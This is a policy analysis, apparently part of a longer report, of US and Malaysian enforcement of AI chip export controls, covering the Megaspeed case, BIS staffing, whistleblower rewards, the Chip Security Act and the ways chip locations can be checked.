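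Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. He said the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, "but Commerce has the pen". MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell made a similar complaint in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that, after BIS listed the company, Senator Pete Ricketts said the department still had to explain why it had taken so long.

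Commerce has defended its investigation but has not publicly explained the delay in listing the company. The joint statement credits the department with spotting the problem, requesting the records and inspecting the site, but does not mention the Entity List. Unnamed sources told Axios that from autumn 2025 White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick and his advisers to act, and that Bessent later confronted Lutnick at a White House meeting. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios that no such conversation took place, a denial Inquisitr also reported.

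### How far the request for records got

The request to Nvidia seems to have produced results quickly. Within two months, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed and investigators had visited the company. The joint statement doesn't say which records Nvidia handed over or why it stopped the sales. The request also covered indirect sales, so it could reveal chips that Megaspeed had bought through distributors, if Nvidia knew about them.

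A targeted request to one company can also affect other companies. *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law firm's article in The Legal 500, predicts that suppliers will ask distributors and resellers for more documents about end users, and sooner. Enforcement could therefore lead companies to create some of the records that a registry would require, although the records would stay in the companies' own files.

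But BIS could not make the request until it suspected Megaspeed. The inquiry opened sometime in 2024, so between four and 17 months passed before investigators asked for the records. The departments attribute the first suspicion to "proactive monitoring" without saying what they monitored. If they monitored export filings, the case would be good evidence for making better use of existing data, but if they relied on intelligence or press reports, it would be weak evidence about the value of those filings. With a registry, officials could have followed Megaspeed's purchases as they happened, though a growing cloud company that buys many chips can look like an ordinary customer.

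The stronger argument for regular reporting concerns the period after June 2025. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports a claim by Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized BIS's earlier guidance, that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia put it on the "no sell" list. McGuire also asked whether Nvidia's decision covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, which BIS put on the Entity List a week later. His claim remains unproven, but monthly reports from every reseller could have settled it within weeks. Without them, investigators have to identify each possible seller and ask it separately.

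More data would probably not have shortened the rest of the delay. BIS listed Megaspeed 18 months after requesting the records and 17 months after visiting the company. The listing required evidence of a risk, which is much easier to establish than a crime. The need to keep the investigation secret cannot explain the wait either, since Megaspeed knew about it once agents had interviewed its chief executive.

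The criminal case may explain some of it. Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Prosecutors often want other agencies to hold off to avoid disturbing witnesses or evidence. However, BIS had listed Megaspeed by November 2026, while the criminal investigation was still open, and nobody has explained publicly why it could not have done so a year earlier.

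Governments may also have failed to share what they knew. Singapore held the passport of Megaspeed's former chief executive for eight months while it sought American help in tracing server shipments, and two sources described limited cooperation from Washington, according to RedState. HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* reports that Singaporean police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role, and are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. If Washington had shipping records that would have helped, it could have shared them without a new reporting law.

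### The pause in Entity List additions

Megaspeed was one of many companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not list during this period. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 29 entries on 8 October 2025, 19 of them under China. BIS then added no more entries for over 13 months, until it listed Megaspeed. By June 2026 the gap was already the longest in more than a decade, according to a CSIS researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026).

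A committee decides who goes on the list. According to BIS, its members are the Departments of Commerce, which chairs it, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Adding a company takes a majority vote, and removing one takes a unanimous vote. Of the four agencies that Bessent named, three can sit on the committee (State, Defense and the Treasury) and the US Trade Representative's office cannot. Those three would have had a majority, with three votes out of five. Without the Treasury, State and Defense would have had two out of four, which is not a majority.

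Under BIS's regulations, the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair, a Commerce official, circulates a proposal, unless all members agree to wait. BIS still has to publish the result. Commerce can therefore delay both circulation and publication, even when other agencies have the votes. Ricketts has proposed a bill to force a listing decision within 30 days, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The bill would not make much difference unless its deadline started when any agency proposed a company and also covered publication.

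The committee approved listing Chinese companies including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT in 2025, but BIS had still not published the additions by June 2026, two people told Reuters. In all, the government had held off listing DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies flagged as national security risks. Another source said officials had identified dozens of other Chinese companies for selling restricted Nvidia chips to universities. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had reportedly avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly explain the delay, but said it used many enforcement tools every day.

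During the pause, the government had information that sellers lacked. A US supplier would probably recognize DeepSeek's name, but it might know nothing about a small trading company that officials had linked to restricted chips. BIS could have warned every exporter that checks the list by publishing that company's name. A registry would not have helped, because officials had already identified the companies.

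One argument for waiting was that China could have responded to new listings by cutting exports of processed rare earths, which carmakers and defence companies need. China controls most of the world's supply. A government may reasonably decide that avoiding such cuts matters more than listing another hundred companies, some of which would soon set up new shells. But that is a trade policy choice, which a larger BIS budget would not change. Supporters of reporting could reply that a registry might depend less on such choices. For instance, a law could automatically stop sales to any buyer who failed to account for its chips, so officials would have to intervene to let a sale go ahead.

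The effect of the Megaspeed listing is disputed. McGuire pointed out that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a label that brings more foreign-made goods under the restrictions. He argued that the listing would therefore do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia chips, most of which come from TSMC in Taiwan. BIS rejected this argument. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports BIS, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The omission could leave Megaspeed some access to weaker processors and networking chips, according to the article.

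By then, Megaspeed's suppliers already needed a licence under the rule that took effect on 19 November. The listing made a refusal much more likely. A listing would have mattered more in the summer of 2025, when a reseller in Singapore or Malaysia could generally sell advanced chips to a local company without applying to BIS.

### BIS's budget, staff and data systems

BIS is a small agency for the work it does. It licenses and polices exports of machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and thousands of other products besides chips.

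| Resource | Approximate figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $235 million, up from $191 million the year before | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Budget request | $450 million | Fiscal year 2027 |
| Enforcement agents | 150 | 2024 |
| Export control officers abroad | A dozen, about half of them covering East, South and Southeast Asia | 2024 |
| End-use checks | 1,000 to 1,500 a year, for all controlled goods | Early 2020s |

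Congress funded the start of fiscal year 2027 with a stopgap law. Such laws usually hold agencies to about the previous year's spending, so BIS has probably not yet received the increase it asked for.

If a dozen officers carried out all the end-use checks, each would make about 80 to 125 a year. Agents visiting from the United States do some of the checks, but even so, few officers can spend long at one site. If a tenth of the checks concerned AI chips, BIS would visit 100 to 150 such sites a year worldwide. It could hire 100 more agents for $25 million a year, a small part of the proposed $215 million increase, assuming each agent costs $250,000 a year including travel and support.

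BIS's computer systems may be a bigger obstacle. CSIS reported in 2022 that BIS analysts relied heavily on Google searches and spreadsheets, and that the main trade databases had only basic functions and often crashed. BIS has had some money for improvements since then, but if it still struggles to search the records it has, it would struggle more with a registry of millions of serial numbers. Better software would be useful with or without a registry, so it is one of the least controversial things to fund.

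For example, BIS may have had useful records in the March 2026 smuggling case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges a conspiracy to divert servers that were assembled in the United States. Shipping such servers abroad normally requires an export declaration. Software that screened these declarations might flag a suspicious customer early, though it would rely on what the exporter declared.

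Commerce and the US Department of Justice say their record shows that existing enforcement works. They count 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving chips allegedly worth billions of dollars. They also claim an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties for export violations compared with the Biden administration, but don't explain in their statement how they calculated this. BIS fined one company, the disk-drive maker Seagate, $300 million in 2023, so an eighteen-fold increase in total penalties would mean at least $5.4 billion. The departments may have compared something else, such as average penalties.

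The number of defendants is easier to interpret, but it doesn't measure the share of smuggling that authorities catch. Six investigations could cover most of the large networks or only the careless ones. Officials would need an independent estimate of total diversion to know which, and published estimates for 2024 range from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

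The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal chip exports. The government could then learn about smuggling without making every honest company file reports. The Senate passed the bill, sponsored by Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Mark Warner, in May 2026.

According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would give BIS 120 days after it became law to set up a secure website for tips. People whose original information led to a successful enforcement action could receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines collected, paid from a fund financed by export-control penalties. Federal employees acting within their duties could not claim a reward. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The bill would forbid employers to dismiss or harass employees who lawfully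 reported violations.

A whistleblower who reported the $120 million order of servers with 2,400 H100s could receive between $24 million and $72 million if BIS imposed and collected the maximum civil penalty of $240 million. Rounds' office said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. A network of that size needs people to buy, store, relabel and ship the servers, and any of them might decide that the reward was worth the risk.

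But BIS can pay informants only a share of what it collects. A shell company in Malaysia may have no money left by the time investigators find it, so its employees would have little to gain from reporting it. The incentive is much stronger inside a large server maker or distributor that could pay a heavy fine. Employees there might also notice that a customer's address was false or that a manager had ignored a warning. Managers might be more careful if they knew employees could be well paid for reporting them, even if nobody ever did.

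Tips have already exposed at least one alleged scheme. In a case separate from Megaspeed's, Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 after searching 22 locations. The law minister, K Shanmugam, said in CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* that an anonymous tip prompted the investigation. Police found that servers from Dell and Supermicro had gone to Malaysia, but didn't know whether the servers had stayed there. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," Shanmugam said. Police needed other governments' help to follow the chips, so he asked the US and Malaysian authorities for information.

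A reward programme could also create a backlog. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets and pays awards in the same 10 to 30 per cent range, received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, more than half of them from two people. BIS would attract far fewer, since it polices a much smaller field. But even 500 a year would be more than three for every enforcement agent, and staff would have to decide within weeks which ones were credible. Congress would need to pay for that work from the start, because the fund would be empty until BIS had collected fines.

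Whistleblowers can't replace a registry for every purpose. A tip may reveal who diverted a shipment and how, including facts that no seller would report. But officials can't use tips to count the world's AI chips or list their owners, and they won't get a tip about a scheme if everyone involved keeps quiet. These gaps matter less for catching smugglers, and relying on tips places almost no burden on honest companies.

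After the Senate vote, the bill went to the House of Representatives, which had to pass it before the President could sign it. Gulf News reported in late November that several bipartisan export-control bills were likely to become part of the annual defence legislation, but did not say whether the whistleblower bill was one of them.

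## Whether reports can be trusted without checking the chips

Smugglers can lie when they report where their chips are, so some people conclude that compulsory reports are of little use unless somebody checks the hardware. Others reply that even a false report is useful, because it may contradict another company's report and gives prosecutors a clear offence to charge.

Tax collection offers some support for the second view, because people report their income more accurately when someone else reports it too. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans leave out about 55 per cent of income subject to little or no third-party reporting, but only about 6 per cent of income that banks and other payers report in detail.

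This works because a bank has no reason to help its customer cheat, but a chip smuggler can control both ends of a sale. If the man who bought 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company had been required to report them, his first report would have been true and would have matched the reseller's. After shipping the chips to China, he could have kept reporting that they were in Malaysia, and his Chinese buyer would have been unlikely to correct him. Only the data centre could have contradicted him, if it also had to report and wasn't part of the scheme.

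A false report would still make a prosecutor's job easier, because it is simpler to prove that a buyer knew the chips weren't where he said they were than to prove what he meant to do when he bought them. But somebody would first have to find out that the chips were gone. In the November 2026 rule, the presumption that Holland & Knight describe covers data centres that withhold customer information, but not those that give false information.

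Both positions depend on some checking, and they differ mainly over how much. Random checks on a few sites might be enough to keep a large distributor honest, since it has a business to lose. They would do less to deter a shell company that its owner plans to abandon anyway.

### Four ways to check

**Delay-based location signals.** Satellite positioning is a poor fit for AI chips, which have no antenna and sit deep inside buildings. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the usual alternative, which is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. (GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so it has an interest in the idea.)

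A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres of the landmark. (Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 750.)

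Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be just across the border in Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. An answer in 5 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen, but one in 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from Malaysia over a slow connection. A smuggler can't make the chip look nearer than it is unless he has copied its key.

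The result also applies only to the moment when the chip answers, and it doesn't show who owns or rents the chip. A smuggler can keep chips offline. Their failure to respond would be a warning, but chips also stop responding when they break or sit in a warehouse. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips didn't respond on a given day, someone would have to ask about 1,000 chips.

In an on-site inventory, an inspector takes a list of serial numbers and asks to see the machines. She doesn't need to see them all. If 30 of a site's 300 listed servers are missing and she picks 20 at random from the list, there is about an 89 per cent chance that at least one of those 20 will be missing. An inventory can also turn up machines that nobody declared. It proves what was in the building that day, provided the inspector reads each chip's identity electronically rather than relying on the label.

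A company attestation is a signed statement that all of a company's chips are accounted for. It provides no physical proof, but it makes the company liable if the statement is false. It therefore suits an American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia, but is nearly useless for a buyer with no assets or reputation to lose.

**Electricity use.** Running chips draw power, and an operator can't easily hide several megawatts from the grid. But a power reading doesn't show how many chips there are. If the AI chips at a site are drawing 7 megawatts, they could be 10,000 H100s at their maximum of 700 watts each, 7,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s at 1,000 watts each, or a mixture of 5,000 H100s and 3,500 B200s.

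The cluster with fewer chips could also have more computing power. At the TPP scores used in US export rules, 7,000 B200s provide about 252 million TPP and 10,000 H100s about 158 million. Real power readings are even harder to interpret, since most meters include cooling and ordinary servers, and chips draw less when they aren't busy. If the H100s averaged 70 per cent of their maximum draw, 7 megawatts would mean about 14,300 of them.

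Power data is better for catching impossible claims than for detecting chips that have been removed. A site with a 1-megawatt supply can't be running 10,000 H100s, but a careful smuggler could take chips away and keep the power reading steady by running older machines. The power figures that Malaysia plans to collect would therefore be most useful alongside a list of the chips at each site.

| Check | What a good result shows | What it misses |
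|---|---|---|
| Delay-based signal | The chip was within a certain distance of the landmark when it answered | Its owner and user; chips kept offline |
| On-site inventory | Particular machines were in the building that day | Anything that happens after the visit |
| Company attestation | A named firm has accepted liability for the claim | Whether the claim is true |
| Electricity use | The site could, or could not, be running roughly the hardware declared | The number, type and identity of the chips |

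### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would make some check of this kind compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, co-sponsored it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to none, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

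Rehman (2026) quotes the main parts of the committee's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within one year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced chip that a company exports or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, such as China.

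Commerce could choose among periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, attestations, delay-based signals, and other methods it judged good enough. ASF and GeoComply expect location signals to become the main method. The text doesn't require them, and a department under pressure from industry could decide that audits and attestations were enough.

Firms' duty to report problems has changed as the bill has moved through Congress. The original bill required licence holders to report "credible information" of diversion or tampering, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, another bill tracker. The committee's text instead requires Commerce to write a rule under which BIS is notified whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it may legally be, after a reasonable time for repairs. This duty is stronger on paper because an unanswered signal could be enough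 to trigger a report, even if the company has learned nothing about diversion or tampering.

Huizenga (2026) then offered a version of the bill with weaker wording as a House amendment in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It says only that the rule "may include" a reporting requirement, and it ties the security mechanisms to whatever Commerce recommends to Congress.

| Version | What exported chips would need | Deadline | What firms would report to BIS |
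|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | Location verification | 180 days | Credible information of diversion or tampering |
| March 2026, committee text | Any mechanism on the list that Commerce chooses | One year | Any failure to rule out diversion, including signs of tampering |
| June 2026, Huizenga's amendment | The same, in line with Commerce's own recommendations | One year | The same, if Commerce decides to require it |

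The June version also sets out the bill's limits most clearly. It covers chips for AI data centres but excludes chips inside the United States. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely), a feature that stops a chip working outside a permitted area, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, cites the first two of these limits in answer to Nvidia's slogan of "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, but it would have to make further findings about national security and foreign chips, and send Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days beforehand.

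A chip registry would record every sale, whereas the Chip Security Act would check whether each exported chip is still in a permitted place. An honest resale between two Malaysian companies might therefore produce no report under the Act. The Act would also not provide a worldwide total of chips.

But the two could overlap. Huizenga's version allows Commerce to record each exported chip's location and current end user, and to demand that information from anybody involved in designing, making, selling or guarding the chip. This would in effect be a registry of exported chips. Commerce would not have to create the registry, but Rehman argues that it should, because the records would help with enforcement and any later treaty.

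The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the Act to be cheap. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) allows for ten more BIS employees at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million up to 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. Their listed tasks don't include inspections, so CBO seems to assume that companies would carry out and pay for most of the checks.

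CBO also thinks that firms without licences would have the information readily available if Commerce asked for it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a different impression at a Senate hearing on 3 December. He acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the problem arose "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). After three sales, the original seller may have little information about a chip to give Commerce.

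### Progress in the defence bill

The Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's version was still the text of its Armed Services Committee. The Korea Times reported in November that the Senate text already contained the Chip Security Act (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*).

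Support for chip restrictions grew after the scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding them to the final bill, and that lawmakers were circulating revised wording. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. President Trump had not endorsed the bills when The Korea Times reported on the Senate text.

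As of 4 December 2026 the Act was not law, and negotiators do not appear to have published a final text. If they keep the June wording rather than the March one, BIS might not hear about failed checks. If the Act misses this defence bill and doesn't pass separately before the new Congress meets on 3 January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Foster already plans a stricter requirement for the new year, under which a system would verify a licence to operate an advanced chip before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

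Even if the bill passed promptly and the President signed it in late December 2026, the first mechanisms could come as late as December 2027. Commerce would then study improvements, and Rehman calculates that it might not require the improvements until about four years after the Act became law. Chips already installed abroad would not need a mechanism under this wording unless somebody moved them.

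### Whether location checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he privately discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, which summarizes the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster co-sponsors the bill and the conversation is undocumented, so his account is weak evidence by itself.

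Nvidia's own products are better evidence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia would use it to confirm chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections, and would also physically check the chips itself after delivery.

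Location checks are hard to call infeasible when Nvidia, the largest chip designer, is imposing them on customers, but "untested" may still be fair. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia's tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world stock, and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the location feature would come first to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, because older chips have weaker security features. The H100s that smugglers have favoured belong to an older generation.

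Nvidia does not appear to have published accuracy figures, but researchers have tested delay-based location on ordinary internet servers. In 2006 Bamba Gueye and colleagues compared delay measurements with servers' known positions and found a median error of less than 25 kilometres in Western Europe and less than 100 kilometres in the United States. Errors of that size wouldn't prevent the method from telling Malaysia from China, but they could put a data centre in northern Vietnam on the wrong side of the Chinese border. The method also can't tell two neighbouring buildings apart.

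Nobody had a reason to lie about where those servers were, so a 2018 test of commercial proxy services, which relay customers' internet traffic, is closer to the smuggling problem. Zachary Weinberg and colleagues used delays to check where the services really kept 2,269 servers. At least a third were definitely not in the advertised country, and the test could not settle whether another third were. AI chips should be easier to identify, since a signed answer shows which chip is replying, but they may be harder to locate, because the measurement needs landmarks nearby and a regulator would have to place and protect them across Southeast Asia.

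The dispute over feasibility is therefore narrower than the two sides suggest. The system can very probably show that a chip isn't in China if the chip's owner cooperates. Nobody has shown publicly how it performs when thousands of owners try to cheat it, or how many false alarms it would produce.

### "Periodic" inspections and nuclear safeguards

Physical inspections avoid most of these technical doubts, but Rehman objects to the bill calling them "periodic", because a company that knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare. She claims no legal expertise, but compares them to nuclear inspections, which she says have to be random or at very short notice.

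The comparison is broadly right. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreement with governments, which dates from the early 1970s, provides for scheduled inspections with 24 hours' or a week's notice, depending on the facility. But it also lets the agency make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. Under the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that many countries have accepted, inspectors already at a site can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice.

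Nuclear inspectors also seal containers and install cameras so that they can tell on their next visit whether anybody has moved material. They visit more often where a country could quickly turn the material into a weapon. For unused plutonium, the agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month.

A yearly chip audit on a known date would have none of these advantages. A smuggler could wait for the inspector to leave in January, ship the servers in February and have 11 months before anyone looked again. He might borrow similar servers to show at the next visit. If each month instead brought a one-in-twelve chance of a surprise visit, the inspector would still visit once a year on average, and there would be a 23 per cent chance of a visit within three months of the shipment. Detection would be far from certain, but the smuggler could no longer plan around the date.

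Inspectors can learn something even when they are blocked. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked, The Korea Times reported. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, so the blocked inspections alone were enough to end the sales.

Commerce could require surprise visits under the bill as it stands, because "periodic" does not have to mean predictable. It could also combine visits with daily location signals, which would serve the same purpose as the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use. Inspectors would go first to the sites where chips had stopped responding, and to a few others at random, since a chip that responds from the right place may still have the wrong owner.

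## How far one government's demand reaches abroad

A BIS inspector can enter a data centre in Malaysia only if the Malaysian government allows it, and US demands for records face a similar limit. The companies that design, make, sell and use an AI chip usually fall under different countries' laws, so each government can compel only some of them to hand over records.

Suppose a Taiwanese company puts eight Nvidia H100 chips into a server and sells it to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells it to a Malaysian company, which installs it in rented space near Kuala Lumpur and rents its computing power to a developer in Indonesia. A US court can order Nvidia to hand over its sales records. Taiwan can demand the server maker's delivery papers, Singapore the distributor's invoice, and Malaysia the lease. If the server later turns up in China, each of these governments may find that the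 sale on its territory was legal.

### How US rules follow a foreign-made chip

The United States claims control over most foreign-made AI chips through its foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad falls under US export controls if a company made it directly with certain US technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment is a product of that technology. Designers lay out chips with American software, and TSMC's factories contain American machines, so practically every advanced AI chip made outside China meets this test. The rule also depends on where the chip is going, but for advanced chips it still covers the whole world, according to Morrison Foerster.

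Many foreign-made goods are exempt from US controls if controlled American parts make up no more than a quarter of their value. Under the November 2026 rule, a seller can't use that exemption if it knows the chips are meant for a prohibited data-centre use. The rule also applies to later owners who never dealt with an American company. If a Malaysian operator bought used servers from a bankrupt neighbouring company, it would still need BIS's permission before renting large amounts of their computing power to Chinese companies.

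America's allies have no close equivalent. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) compared the export-control laws of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and found that all six could put advanced chips on a control list but that their other powers were much narrower than BIS's. In 2019, for example, Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, where the licence requirement didn't apply.

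The US claim is weaker when a company exports computing power rather than chips. WilmerHale describes the November rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, because it covers a service that non-American companies provide. BIS had earlier supported a bill to regulate remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A foreign data-centre operator could cite that support if BIS tried to penalize it for renting out computing power without a licence.

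### Why control over a sale does not open the buyer's files

BIS can demand re-export records from foreign companies, but it can enforce a demand only through a court with power over the company. An office in the United States may be enough to give a US court that power. In 1984 a US appeals court upheld fines of $1.825 million against the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Miami. The bank had been slow to produce records from its Cayman Islands branch, where secrecy law restricted disclosure. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that a foreign law against disclosure does not by itself prevent a US court from ordering it, although judges should consider the other country's interests.

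These precedents would help BIS against a large distributor with American offices. It is less clear that they would help against a foreign parent whose only American presence is a separate subsidiary, since a subsidiary usually can't order its parent to hand over files. They would be nearly useless against a Malaysian shell company with no American staff, property or bank account.

BIS therefore relies mainly on buyers' need for chips. The supplier has to ask the data centre about its customers, and a data centre that won't answer may not get the chips. According to the National Law Review, the supplier must also warn the buyer that changing to a restricted use later requires BIS's permission. Buyers' need for chips gives BIS the most influence before delivery. Afterwards, a data centre that wants the next generation of chips still has a reason to cooperate, but a smuggler who planned only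 one order does not.

BIS also puts pressure on governments. In the November rule, it warns that it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system for countries that "tolerate evasion". Malaysia has good reason to take this seriously, because data centres accounted for 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. But even under this pressure, the Malaysian government can't provide information it doesn't have.

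### Malaysia's controls and its planned disclosure law

Malaysia first restricted the movement of AI chips on 14 July 2025, a week after Bloomberg reported that Washington was planning curbs on shipments to the country. The trade ministry (MITI) announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) did not mention imports, so officials could learn about chips leaving Malaysia, if exporters told them, without having any record of their arrival.

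The legal duty seems narrower than the announcement. MITI used a section of the Strategic Trade Act that requires 30 days' notice when an exporter knows or suspects that goods will serve a "restricted activity". Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a Malaysian law firm's briefing, explains that the term means activities connected with weapons of mass destruction, or dealings with people involved in them. On a plain reading, a company sending H100s to an ordinary Chinese internet firm would not have to notify anyone. Rahmat Lim thought MITI might still demand notice in every case. If it did, a company that deliberately did not give notice could face a fine of up to RM20 million (roughly $5 million).

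On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a broader plan for a new law. It would require data centres to disclose their electricity use, the number of graphics processors they import, and their operators, locations and largest cloud customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating. Johari said that some tenants had rented space, imported chips and later re-exported them. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that he also offered to confirm information for US authorities if they asked.

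Six days later, Johari said he had not yet seen documents showing that tenants had traded the chips. "We cannot simply accuse," he told reporters, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Investigators would ask the customs department for shipping manifests and try to find out who had sent what, and when. By then Malaysia was also investigating Megaspeed's local subsidiary, although Johari had said on 12 November that there were no plans to investigate it.

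The plan narrowed on 24 November, when Johari told The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that operators would have to declare only processors subject to US export controls. He also said the ministry did not yet have details of data centres' customers in China. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, which carried the report, adds that the government expects to present the data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. The US deadline for data centres with large Chinese customers is 17 February 2027, probably before Malaysia has a disclosure law.

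The narrower duty would spare operators some paperwork, but it would make electricity readings harder to use. Suppose a data centre declares 5,000 H100s, which draw up to 3.5 megawatts, while all the AI chips on the site draw 6 megawatts. The other 2.5 megawatts could be going to chips the operator doesn't have to declare, or to controlled chips it has hidden.

Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that the lack of customer data was understandable. Nobody had previously required operators to disclose it, and confidentiality agreements with clients bound most of them. A Malaysian law could override those agreements, but colocation operators may not know who uses their tenants' computers. To close that gap, the bill would also have to require the tenant or importer to disclose this information. Tan wanted a secure and confidential reporting system first.

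On 1 December Johari told Parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Officials wanted the list to create registry records and watch whether buyers moved the equipment elsewhere.

Malaysian customs should have the consignee's name for every declared server, but probably can't tell which servers contain AI chips. With a list of buyers, officials could search existing customs entries by name and might then find shipments those companies had sent abroad.

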